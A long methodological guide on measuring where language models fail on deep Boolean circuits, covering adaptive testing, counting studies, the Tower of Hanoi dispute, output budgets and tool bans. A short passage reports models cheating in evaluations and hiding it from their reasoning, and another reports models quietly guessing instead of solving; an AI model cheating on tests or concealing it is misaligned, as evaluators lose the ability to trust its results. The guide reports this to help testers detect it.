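Results from agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are mixed. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, below the 33% expected from a constant error rate. The average for all ten models in that study fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, above the expected 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, also finds real curves both above and below what a constant error rate would give.

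A tester should therefore measure both the error rate per gate and the threshold, rather than work out the error rate from the threshold or predict the threshold from accuracy on short circuits.

### Choosing which depths to test

The simplest plan is a fixed grid, with the same number of questions at each depth, as in the example above. Every model answers the same questions, the tester can send them all at once, and any odd feature of the curve is visible. But a fixed grid wastes questions. In the example, a question at depth 12 gives about 300 times as much information about the threshold as one at depth 24, where the model is guessing. Putting 300 questions at depth 11 and 300 at depth 16 would have narrowed the interval from 2.5 levels to about 1.7. The six-depth grid would need roughly 1,300 questions to get the same improvement. But choosing depths 11 and 16 requires knowing roughly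 where the threshold is, so the test has to adapt as results come in.

Researchers studying human perception have long used staircases, which make the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones. In a hearing experiment, *Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025) made the task harder after two right answers in a row and easier after one wrong answer. This staircase settles where the chance of two right answers in a row is one half, so *p*² = ½ and the accuracy *p* is 70.7%. To settle at exactly 75%, the tester can make the circuit one level deeper after a right answer and three levels shallower after a wrong one, since these steps cancel out on average at that accuracy. The simplest staircase, with one equal step up or down after each answer, settles at 50%. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) notes that this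 is chance on a two-choice task. The circuits would therefore keep getting deeper while the model guessed.

A staircase needs only a few dozen questions, but each can be chosen only after the previous one is answered, and the result gives little information about the slope. A staircase can also move outside the range of possible difficulties. In the hearing experiment, one participant made so many errors at low speeds that the procedure produced a negative speed, and the researchers had to discard three staircases.

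Sinha and colleagues used binary search to find the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time in one reply. The limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Binary search covers a wide range quickly because it halves the remaining range after every test, but it can't correct for a misleading result. If a model's true accuracy at some level is 84%, it will score below 80% on 100 questions about one time in ten, and the search will then never test a higher level.

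Bayesian methods use all the answers so far to choose the next question. They start with a distribution over plausible thresholds and slopes, update it after each answer, and ask the question expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. *ALINE* (2025) compares a neural network trained to choose questions with two established methods of this kind. When the aim was to find the threshold and slope, the network's questions clustered near the estimated threshold. This is efficient if the curve has the assumed shape, but it provides little evidence that would reveal a different shape.

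A tester can begin with 20 questions at each of six depths and fit the curve to find its overall shape. The tester can then make the fit more precise by sending a few hundred more questions, in batches, at the depths where the model scores about 65% and 90%.

### Item response theory

Adaptive tests for language models mostly rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test taker on one scale. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use the formula

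p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance that a weak model gets it right anyway. If *b* is the depth of the circuit, this is the accuracy curve from the start of this section, with θ as the threshold d0. The two approaches differ in where the difficulties come from. On an ordinary benchmark, the tester has to estimate them from the results of many earlier models.

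Li, Tang and colleagues estimated question difficulties from more than 3,000 models. Their program, ATLAS, tests a new model by choosing each question at random from the five most informative at the model's current estimated ability. It asks at least 30 questions and stops when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. It needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark, including 41 of the 5,600 in HellaSwag, a test of common sense. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method, with difficulties estimated from 102 models, to follow models during training. On the knowledge test MMLU, its scores were steadier and better at predicting results on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth of the questions. Separate comparisons showed that the ability scale made the scores more valid and the adaptive choice of questions made them less noisy.

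*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) also accounts for how much reasoning a model writes for each question. On a set of competition maths problems, this usually gave a more accurate estimate from the same number of questions.

With a circuit generator, the tester doesn't need thousands of earlier models, because depth already puts the questions in approximate order of difficulty, though circuits of the same depth can differ. *A-RSI* (2026) tested ways of predicting which generated questions about images would be hard, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. Models predicting their own mistakes scored about 0.50, a predictor based on the program behind each question scored 0.58 to 0.61, and predictions based on other models' results scored 0.72 to 0.82. Running two or three reference models on a new set of circuits is therefore worthwhile, even when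 the generator supplies the depth of each circuit.

Adaptive tests on fixed question banks have other weaknesses. Their difficulty estimates come from older models, and a newer model may find different questions hard. Li, Tang and colleagues checked this by holding back whole model families and newer models, and found that the estimates carried over "reasonably well". The tests also reuse the most informative questions often, which makes those questions more likely to leak. A generator avoids this reuse by producing new questions at the chosen depth.

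### Stable Counting Capacity

The largest published search for a failure point uses counting, which is even simpler than a circuit task. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave models a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared. They called the greatest length a model could handle its Stable Counting Capacity.

Dai and Fan found the difficulty at which a model begins to fail by testing it on increasingly high ranges of lengths. The first range centred on 32 items. For each range, the program drew 16 random lengths between 0.8 and 1.2 times the centre and compared the model's answers with the true counts. If the average error was below 5% of the centre, the model moved up to a higher range, such as 51 to 77, then 102 to 154, then 205 to 307. After a failure, the program searched between the highest range passed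 and the lowest range failed. Because the lengths within a range varied, a model couldn't pass by always giving the same round number. Dai and Fan estimated that a guessing strategy would pass about 0.025% of the time.

All 126 model variants reached a limit, their counting capacity, far below the amount of text they could accept. They counted almost perfectly up to that limit and then failed abruptly, often answering 500 or 1,000 when the true count was far from either. About 5% of all replies contained no valid number. Reasoning versions of the same models used several times as many tokens but improved little and sometimes had a lower capacity. Capacity correlated only weakly to moderately with scores on GPQA Diamond (science questions), SWE-bench Verified (programming) and ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles). Among models trained after ARC-AGI-2 came out, however, those with larger capacities did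 clearly better on it.

Whether a model passes the 5% rule depends heavily on how large its rare mistakes are. On a rung centred on 256, a model could miscount every string by 12 and still pass. But if it counted 15 strings exactly right and answered "1,000" for the other, which had 256 items, its average error would be 18% and it would fail.

In a revised version of the paper, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Dai and Fan replaced the ladder with a test of every length in turn, starting at 1. They tested 205 models and counted only exact answers as correct. They defined capacity as the length that best separated mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. They didn't use the first wrong answer as the cutoff, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model later got a longer string right. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus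 4 with reasoning.

The drop was still abrupt, with accuracy typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the capacity. A constant error rate per item would make that stretch twice as long as the capacity, so the drop was about 20 times sharper than accumulating errors would explain. Despite this sharpness, the location of the drop could differ by 20% to 30% between scans of the same model, far more than the margin of error calculated from a single scan.

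### Counting and rule following

In the original paper, Dai and Fan concluded that a model counts by using a limited set of internal states, like fingers, rather than by following a rule, and that it guesses when these states run out. They took this as evidence that language models can't be relied on to follow even simple rules.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the models not having grasped the rule "add one for each item". That rule works for any symbol, but the models' limits depended on how the string was written. In the revised study, Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Counting capacity also has little to do with how recent a model is. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618, while its successor, Opus 4.7, reached 158.

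Other results count against the strong conclusion. In 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past its limit, its answer was off by exactly 100. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, it was right on 233 of 240 strings of up to 479 items, well beyond its normal limit of about 350. A model that had fallen back on guessing could not do that, so Gemini must have kept most of the count and made its mistake in the hundreds.

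Across 77 models tested on counting with reasoning on and off, reasoning used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero. The reason seems specific to the task. A string of identical letters has no landmarks, so a model that writes "50 so far" can't tell which letter it had reached. Reasoning did help when models tracked objects as they swapped places, a task that also applies a simple rule repeatedly but gives each step a name. It improved 12 of 13 models, with a median improvement of 4.6-fold. A circuit is much more like this task than like counting, because every gate has its own label.

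The weak correlations with other benchmarks could mean that those benchmarks miss an important weakness, as Dai and Fan first argued, or that counting identical letters matters little for most work. In the revised version, they drop the claim about rule following. They present counting as a possible test of how well a model keeps track of a long task, and say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for such work. Their best evidence is a correlation, across 24 models, between counting performance and the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long those tasks take humans.

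The experiments show that models have a sharp and fairly repeatable limit on this task, but that the limit depends on how the question is written and is a poor predictor of performance on tasks with labelled steps. A threshold for circuits likewise applies only to one notation and one kind of circuit.

### Curves that dip and recover

The accuracy curve can only fall as difficulty increases, but measured accuracy sometimes drops and then recovers, as it did at particular depths in the Novel Operator Test. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots in a picture models could count with 80% accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 150, with 95% intervals of 100 to 200 for Flash and 50 to 200 for Pro. Pro's interval was wider because it did badly at one level in the middle.

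Chance alone produces some dips. Even if the true curve is perfectly smooth, about one test in three with eight depths will have at least one score outside its 95% range. To judge a dip, the tester can compare it with the fitted curve. In the example above, the curve predicts 96% at depth 8, with a standard error of about 2 points. A score of 92% there could easily be bad luck, but a score of 82% could not.

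The tester should then run new questions at that depth and the depths next to it. If the dip disappears, the original result was probably noise, and the tester should pool the old and new questions instead of dropping the old ones. If the dip remains, the tester should first check the generator, which may produce unusually hard circuits or unbalanced answers at that depth. Running other models on the same questions helps, because a fault in the questions should affect most of them.

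If only one model has the dip, a single threshold doesn't describe that model well. Suppose its accuracy falls below 75% at depth 10, recovers at 12, and falls for good at 20. The tester should report both 10 and 20, because the first is the right threshold for someone who needs reliable answers and the second for someone who wants to know the most the model can do. An adaptive search may find only one of them. A staircase that starts with easy circuits may settle at 10, while a binary search may skip the dip and return 20.

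### Models that pass every level

If a model is still above 75% at the deepest level, the data contain no threshold. A fitting program will usually return one anyway, but it comes from the assumed shape of the curve. The right result is a lower bound, such as "above 32". *Give the Model a Finger* gives lower bounds like this for models that passed its largest level. Entering such a model as exactly 32 in an average or a trend would understate the progress of the best models.

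The tester can still estimate the model's accuracy at the deepest level. If the model gets all 200 questions right, its true error rate there is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A model that gets 160 right is also above the threshold, but barely, and will probably fail on slightly deeper circuits.

A run that ends before the model fails gives only a lower bound on the difficulty at which it would fail. Dai and Fan reported such a bound when a model ran out of tokens before it began to miscount.

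### Extending the scale

Scores on a harder version of a test may not be comparable with earlier results. In *MORPHOBENCH*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made easier and harder versions of their questions by changing hints at key steps in a model's reasoning. GPT-5 scored 52.2% on the easier version, 45.3% on the original and 37.7% on the harder one. Models can be ranked within each version, but a score of 38% on the harder version can't be converted into a score on the original. The benchmark also includes circuit puzzles in which the solver must infer what is inside a closed box. Their difficulty rises with the number of exposed terminals, which a tester can report.

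Depth gives a circuit benchmark the same advantage if nothing else changes. Extending the 32-level benchmark to 64 levels makes every prompt about twice as long, even for a question at depth 12. The PROLONG results suggest that the extra length alone could lower accuracy.

The tester therefore needs to run some of the same models on both versions. Li, Tang and colleagues did this to combine groups of questions whose difficulties they had estimated separately. Since every model had answered every question, they could rescale the groups until the results agreed. For circuits, suppose three older models have thresholds of 10, 14 and 20 on the 32-level version and 9, 12.6 and 18 on the 64-level one. The longer prompts have lowered each threshold by 10%, so a new model that reaches 45 on the long version would be at about 50 on the old scale. This estimate is an extrapolation, because none of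 the older models got past depth 20, so the tester should also publish the original 45. The comparison should include some open models, since a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

The levels should also get further apart as they get deeper. When errors per gate fall by a factor of ten, the solvable depth can rise by about the same factor, so increasing the depth by four each time soon becomes too slow. Going from depth 32 to depth 2,000 that way would take 492 new levels, compared with 19 if each level is 25% deeper than the last.

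## Setting output budgets, tools and other test conditions

A model's threshold depends on the test conditions. The same model, tested on the same circuits, can fail at a lower difficulty if the tester cuts its answers off at 1,000 tokens, or not fail at all if it can run code.

### The output budget

The output budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce, including its reasoning. A line such as "g3 = false XOR true = true" takes roughly 12 tokens, depending on the gate names and the model's vocabulary. A model that copies out each gate's definition, looks up both inputs and checks the result might use 40 tokens per gate. The table shows how many tokens each style needs.

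| Gates the answer depends on | At 12 tokens per gate | At 40 tokens per gate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,440 | 4,800 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| 5,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 400,000 |

The largest circuit a model can write out is its output budget divided by the tokens it uses per gate. With 64,000 tokens, that is about 5,300 gates in the short style and 1,600 in the long one. The 32-level benchmark needs far less, since its deepest questions depend on about 120 gates. A budget of 1,000 tokens would cover only 83 gates in the short style. From about depth 23, answers depend on more gates than that, so even a model that made no mistakes would run out of tokens and seem to fail.

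A model can sometimes avoid the limit on circuits because the answer is a single word. It can work out several gates in one line, or stop early and guess. It can't avoid the limit in a puzzle whose answer is a long list of moves, because it has to write out every move.

A tester can set the output budget to about three times what the deepest questions are estimated to need, then rerun some of them with double that budget. If the threshold moves, the original budget was at least partly responsible for where it fell. A high share of truncated answers at any depth is another sign that the budget may be too small, as with the Qwen3.5 models that ran out of tokens on PROLONG.

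### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about output limits began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves.
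- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. The models had to list every move, and a simulator rejected any list that contained an illegal move.

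Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero once the puzzle was large enough. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Around the same point, the models started to write shorter reasoning, although most of their budget was unused. They did no better when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

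Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, endorsed the result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also fail with eight disks. He replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work without mistakes. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, urged readers to rule out mundane explanations before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

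Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, proposed several such explanations, including that the answers were too long for the token budget. In the first version of this reply, Lawsen assumed that models would repeat the whole list of moves after every move, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that models write the list only once. At 10 tokens per move, eight disks then take 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget. Twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take 82,000, so only puzzles with thirteen or more disks exceeded the budget.

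The revised reply accepts that the collapse came well before this limit, but argues that models were choosing to stop. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct, though there were too few trials for a precise result. The standard program is also common in training data, so writing it is weak evidence that a model could carry out the moves.

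Lawsen's strongest objection was that the original paper had counted unsolvable River Crossing puzzles as failures. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse on River Crossing usually began at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. They also found that in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is good evidence that the models weren't merely stopping early, because stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

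The finding about algorithms is less convincing for Checker Jumping. The algorithm in that prompt tries every move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. *LEAD* (2026) used a cleaner design for both Checker Jumping and Tower of Hanoi. Its prompts gave the optimal strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

### Reruns with other models

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single answer can't have been the only problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks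 and often moving back and forth without progress.

The researchers used only solvable cases of River Crossing. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) limited answers to 30,000 tokens, and no model reached the limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models still collapsed on Tower of Hanoi by eight disks. The researchers then gave Claude and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that made one move at a time and reported the new position. With it, the models collapsed even earlier and often got stuck in loops. The researchers ran each test only once and used the versions without extended thinking, so this is weak evidence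 about how reasoning models would use such a tool.

In April 2026, newer models also had limits, but in different places. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles with numbered difficulty levels. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at level 4 of Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on Boolean satisfiability, where the solver looks for inputs that make a formula true, passing every level up to 6 while most others failed from level 3. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 of Rubik's Cube. The token budget was the same at every level, so truncation may have contributed to some failures at the highest levels.

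Utsho and colleagues argue that a sudden drop in accuracy points to pattern matching, because accuracy would decline gradually if the model were following an algorithm. But each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move produces a sharp drop. The table assumes that a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
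|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

One of Apple's results fits a constant error rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. A constant error rate would predict about 3% at nine, or fewer than one expected success in 25 attempts. Other results don't fit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10.

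The reruns support Apple's narrower claim that models of that period made real mistakes on long solutions that fitted within the limit. The broader claim about reasoning in general is much harder to defend, because where models failed depended heavily on the model, the puzzle and what counted as one step in difficulty. A circuit generator avoids two of the problems with the puzzles, since every circuit has an answer and the number of gates can rise in proportion to depth.

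### Reasoning effort and giving up

A model may not use all of a large output budget. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, such as medium or high, that influences how much they write, and even at a fixed setting, the model determines when its output ends.

The clearest study of this is *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in a journal in July 2026. It gave models a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce a particular string. For example, suppose S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72 respectively. These rules can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The test had 200 random grammars, with up to 500 rules of each of two kinds, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

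OpenAI's o3 did best of the eight models, with 70.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The smaller o4-mini scored 59.2%, and the three small open models scored about 48%. All eight were close to chance on the largest grammars.

The standard method of solving these problems takes work that grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times as much work. The OpenAI models' output grew much more slowly, peaking at around 10% of the token limit while the strings were still short, then falling as they got longer.

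Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to work through the rules. On longer ones, they mostly guessed from superficial features, such as length. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini was hidden, but their token use followed the same pattern, so the researchers infer that these models had also started guessing, which they call "quiet quitting". The inference is plausible, but token counts alone aren't enough to tell what the models were doing.

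Whether giving up counts as inability depends on what the score is for. For someone who sends the model a deep circuit and needs the answer, a guess is no more useful if the model could have tried harder, so the threshold at the default setting is the right one. A claim about what the model can't do needs a further test in which the tester raises the effort setting, tells the model to write out every gate, and asks it to continue if it stops early. If accuracy recovers, the first result showed a lack of effort; otherwise, inability becomes more likely, though another prompt might still work. Gemini failed on Tower of Hanoi when it had to give only a few moves at a time, which suggests that giving up wasn't the only cause of its failures there.

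Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a tester can look for signs that it gave up on a circuit, as long as the company reports token counts. If an answer depends on 120 gates, writing one short line per gate takes about 1,440 tokens. A model that uses 300 tokens on such questions and scores 50% probably didn't try to evaluate the whole circuit.

### Allowing or banning tools

A program of about a dozen lines can evaluate any circuit, so a model that can write and run code doesn't have to track the values itself.

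The case for banning tools is that the test is meant to measure unaided tracking. Shojaee and colleagues compare the ban to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether they understand the method. The researchers add that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps reliably may also have trouble writing complex code.

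The case for allowing tools is that people increasingly use models that have them. Writing a program is a sensible way to solve a long circuit, and a ban can make a capable system look much weaker than it is. On the GF(2) benchmark in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), using code raised two leading models' accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100%.

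There are good reasons to test both with and without tools, but the two conditions measure different abilities. The tester should therefore run the same circuits under both and report the scores separately, since an average would describe neither ability. A result might be "depth 14 without tools, above 32 with Python". The first score shows how far the model can track values by itself, and the second shows what a user with a code interpreter can expect.

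The report should also say exactly what the tool does. The tool in Su and colleagues' experiment only made moves and returned positions, which is very different from running code. How the program receives the circuit also matters. If the model has to copy every gate into its code, 10,000 gates take about 120,000 tokens, and the output budget can again create a threshold. If the program can read the circuit from a file, the number of gates hardly affects the length of the answer.

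### Checking that a ban worked

Telling a model not to use tools is a weak control. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

The simplest solution is to run the model without tools, so that the test doesn't rely on the model following an instruction not to use them. Some services run code or web searches on their own servers, so the tester needs to switch these features off and check the log of tool calls. If the test has to run inside a system that includes tools, the tester should block internet access, keep the generator, seeds and answers on another machine, and read a sample of the complete records. A model that solves 2,000-gate circuits in 300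 tokens is worth investigating, because it may have used a tool or found a shortcut.

### The prompt and answer format

Small differences in a prompt's wording can change the task. Lawsen pointed out that Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instruction may have worked on a harder problem than the one the test scored.

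The prompt should define every gate, state the token limit and ask for a last line such as "ANSWER: true". It should let the model lay out its reasoning as it likes, since a required format uses up tokens and can introduce mistakes. The program that reads the answers should look only at the last line in that form, because the first "true" or "false" in a response is often the value of an early gate. Checking a hundred responses by hand will reveal most errors in how the program reads answers.

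Some responses will contain no usable answer, and the tester should record these separately from wrong answers. The table gives an example with invented results for 200 questions at one depth.

| Outcome | How to recognise it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The answer matches the generator's | 120 |
| Wrong | The answer doesn't match | 30 |
| Truncated | The service reports that the model reached its token limit | 34 |
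| Refused or gave up | The model declines, or says that the circuit is too long | 8 |
| Unparsable | The response is complete but has no answer in the right form | 8 |

The model was right on 60% of all questions and 80% of those it answered. With a 75% threshold, it fails by the first measure and passes by the second. A report should give both figures, because the first counts unanswered questions as failures, even if the cause had nothing to do with logic, and the second leaves them out, even if they were unusually hard.

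Neither figure suits the accuracy curve from the previous section, which is based on the assumption that a model can always guess. A model that never answers scores 0% instead of the 50% expected from guessing. To fit the curve, the tester can give each missing answer half a point, the average score for a guess. Here that gives 72.5%.

Published studies differ in how they handle missing answers. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format. Petty and colleagues labelled responses without a prediction "unknown". Utsho and colleagues separated "Fail" from "Collapse", but counted both unparsable and incomplete answers as "Collapse", so readers can't tell from that label whether a larger budget would have helped.

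Server errors don't belong in any of these rows, because the model never had a proper chance to answer. The tester should send those questions again and report any that keep failing. The tester can also rerun questions whose answers were truncated, using a larger output budget, and report those results separately. Rerunning only the questions the model got wrong would inflate the score, since a model that guesses would get half of them right the second time.

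### Temperature and repeated trials

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, it always picks the token it rates most likely. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 did worse on two puzzles at zero than at its usual setting of 1.0, although less randomness might be expected to prevent slips in a long calculation. On Tower of Hanoi, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. On Blocks World with four blocks, its accuracy collapsed at zero, but it solved 44.1% of puzzles at 1.0. The developer's recommended temperature is normally the best choice, and testers should report it. Some companies don't let users change the temperature.

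A model that fails all ten attempts at some size could have a true success rate of up to about 31%, and one that fails all 25 could have a rate of up to about 14%. Running the same circuits several times can show whether mistakes are random. Suppose a model scores 75% and the tester runs every circuit four times. The model will fail about 0.4% of the circuits all four times if its mistakes are random, but about 25% if it always fails the same ones.

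The tester also has to say how repeated answers combine into a score. Shojaee and colleagues made some comparisons with pass@k, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. This makes sense for a long list of moves, but a model that guessed at random five times would pass 97% of yes/no circuits. Taking the most common of several answers is safer, though it also raises the score, so a model that is right 75% of the time gets 84% with three independent attempts.

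### Cost

At $10 per million output tokens, running the 1,600 questions in the 32-level benchmark once would cost $80 if the model wrote 5,000 tokens per answer, and about $1,020 if it wrote 64,000. Testing two tool conditions and two effort settings, with four repeats of each combination, would multiply either cost by 16.

Researchers often save money by asking fewer questions. Petty and colleagues, for example, gave o3 at most two strings of each length and type per grammar, but gave cheaper models up to ten. This widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the result if the remaining questions are a fair sample. Cutting the output budget is a worse way to save, because it affects deep circuits most and can create a threshold depth at which accuracy drops.

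### What to report

A report of a threshold should include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test and the company or software that ran it
- the circuit settings, including depth, width, gate types and listing order, and the generator's version
- the full prompt and the rule for reading answers
- the output budget, the reasoning-effort setting and the temperature
- the average number of tokens used at each depth, next to the estimate for one line per gate
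- which tools the model had, what they could do and how the tester checked any ban
- the number of circuits at each depth, the number of attempts at each circuit and the way attempts combine into a score
- the numbers of right, wrong, truncated, refused and unparsable answers at each depth, and any remaining server errors
- the threshold with its margin of error, given separately for each tool condition and effort setting
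- the total cost, and any questions or conditions the tester left out to save money

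## Comparing scores with and without written reasoning

A model should do better on deep circuits when it can write out its reasoning than in the answer-only condition. When it has to answer immediately, its fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can compute.

The gap between the two scores should be small on shallow circuits and widen with depth, until the model begins to fail with written reasoning too. The table shows this for an imaginary model whose accuracy curves have thresholds at depth 6 without written reasoning and depth 24 with it.

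| Depth | Answer only | Written reasoning | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 75.0% | 100.0% | 25.0 |
| 12 | 50.4% | 99.6% | 49.2 |
| 24 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 32 | 50.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 |

An average gap would depend on which depths the tester chose, so it is better to report the two thresholds.

### What a single forward pass can compute

Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, makes this argument precise. A complexity class is the set of problems that a certain kind of solver can handle. Most solvers in the table below are themselves circuits, so a circuit can be either the question or the machine that answers it. The number of gates in a solver can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

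| Class | What the solver can use | A task in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | A fixed depth, with AND and OR gates that read any number of inputs | A chain of AND gates |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | A chain of XOR gates |
| NC1 | Two-input gates, with a depth that grows with the logarithm of the question's length | Nested expressions |
| P | Any ordinary program whose running time grows as a fixed power of the question's length | General circuits |

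Each class contains the ones above it. Fixed depth is the restriction that resembles a language model's, because a longer prompt gives a transformer more tokens to process in parallel but no more layers.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that answers without written reasoning can solve only problems in AC0 if it stores every number with a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length, the limit is TC0. The TC0 proof covers fixed-point numbers, not the floating-point numbers that most models use.

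Writing a few tokens doesn't lift these limits. If each token is either "true" or "false", ten tokens can form 1,024 different texts, and a wide enough solver could check all of them at once without writing anything. The limits therefore still hold when the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. A hundred tokens can form about 10^30 texts, which is far too many to check.

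Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes *T* tokens of reasoning can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can. In their construction, the model writes the value of one gate at a time. For the six-gate circuit with its original inputs, it would write "false, true, true, false, false, false". To produce the third value, it looks up the first two and applies XOR. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for each prompt length, but not that training will find them.

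The number of written reasoning steps therefore depends on the circuit's size, whereas depth matters more without written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) studies models that run their layers repeatedly without writing anything between rounds. If such a model is large enough, it can compute a whole level of gates at once, so the 32-level benchmark would take about 32 rounds, compared with up to 128 written steps.

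An ordinary model can't repeat its layers, but the same reasoning suggests that its answer-only score should depend mainly on the circuit's depth. A tester can check this with two sets of 60-gate circuits, one with 15 levels of 4 gates and the other with 5 levels of 12. The shallower set should be easier when the model gives only an answer, but the two sets should be about equally hard when it writes out its reasoning.

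### Which limits depend on conjectures

Even a deeply nested expression can be evaluated in a few rounds of parallel work. The solver picks an inner part containing between a third and two thirds of the operations and evaluates it. At the same time, it evaluates the rest twice, once assuming the inner part is true and once assuming it is false, and then keeps the version that applies. If it splits every piece in the same way, an expression with 1,000 operations is reduced to single operations after about 17 rounds. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the expression's size, which is why evaluating nested expressions is in NC1.

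They are also as hard as any problem in that class, because you can write any circuit of logarithmic depth as a nested expression of manageable length. Copying the shared gates at most doubles the text with each level.

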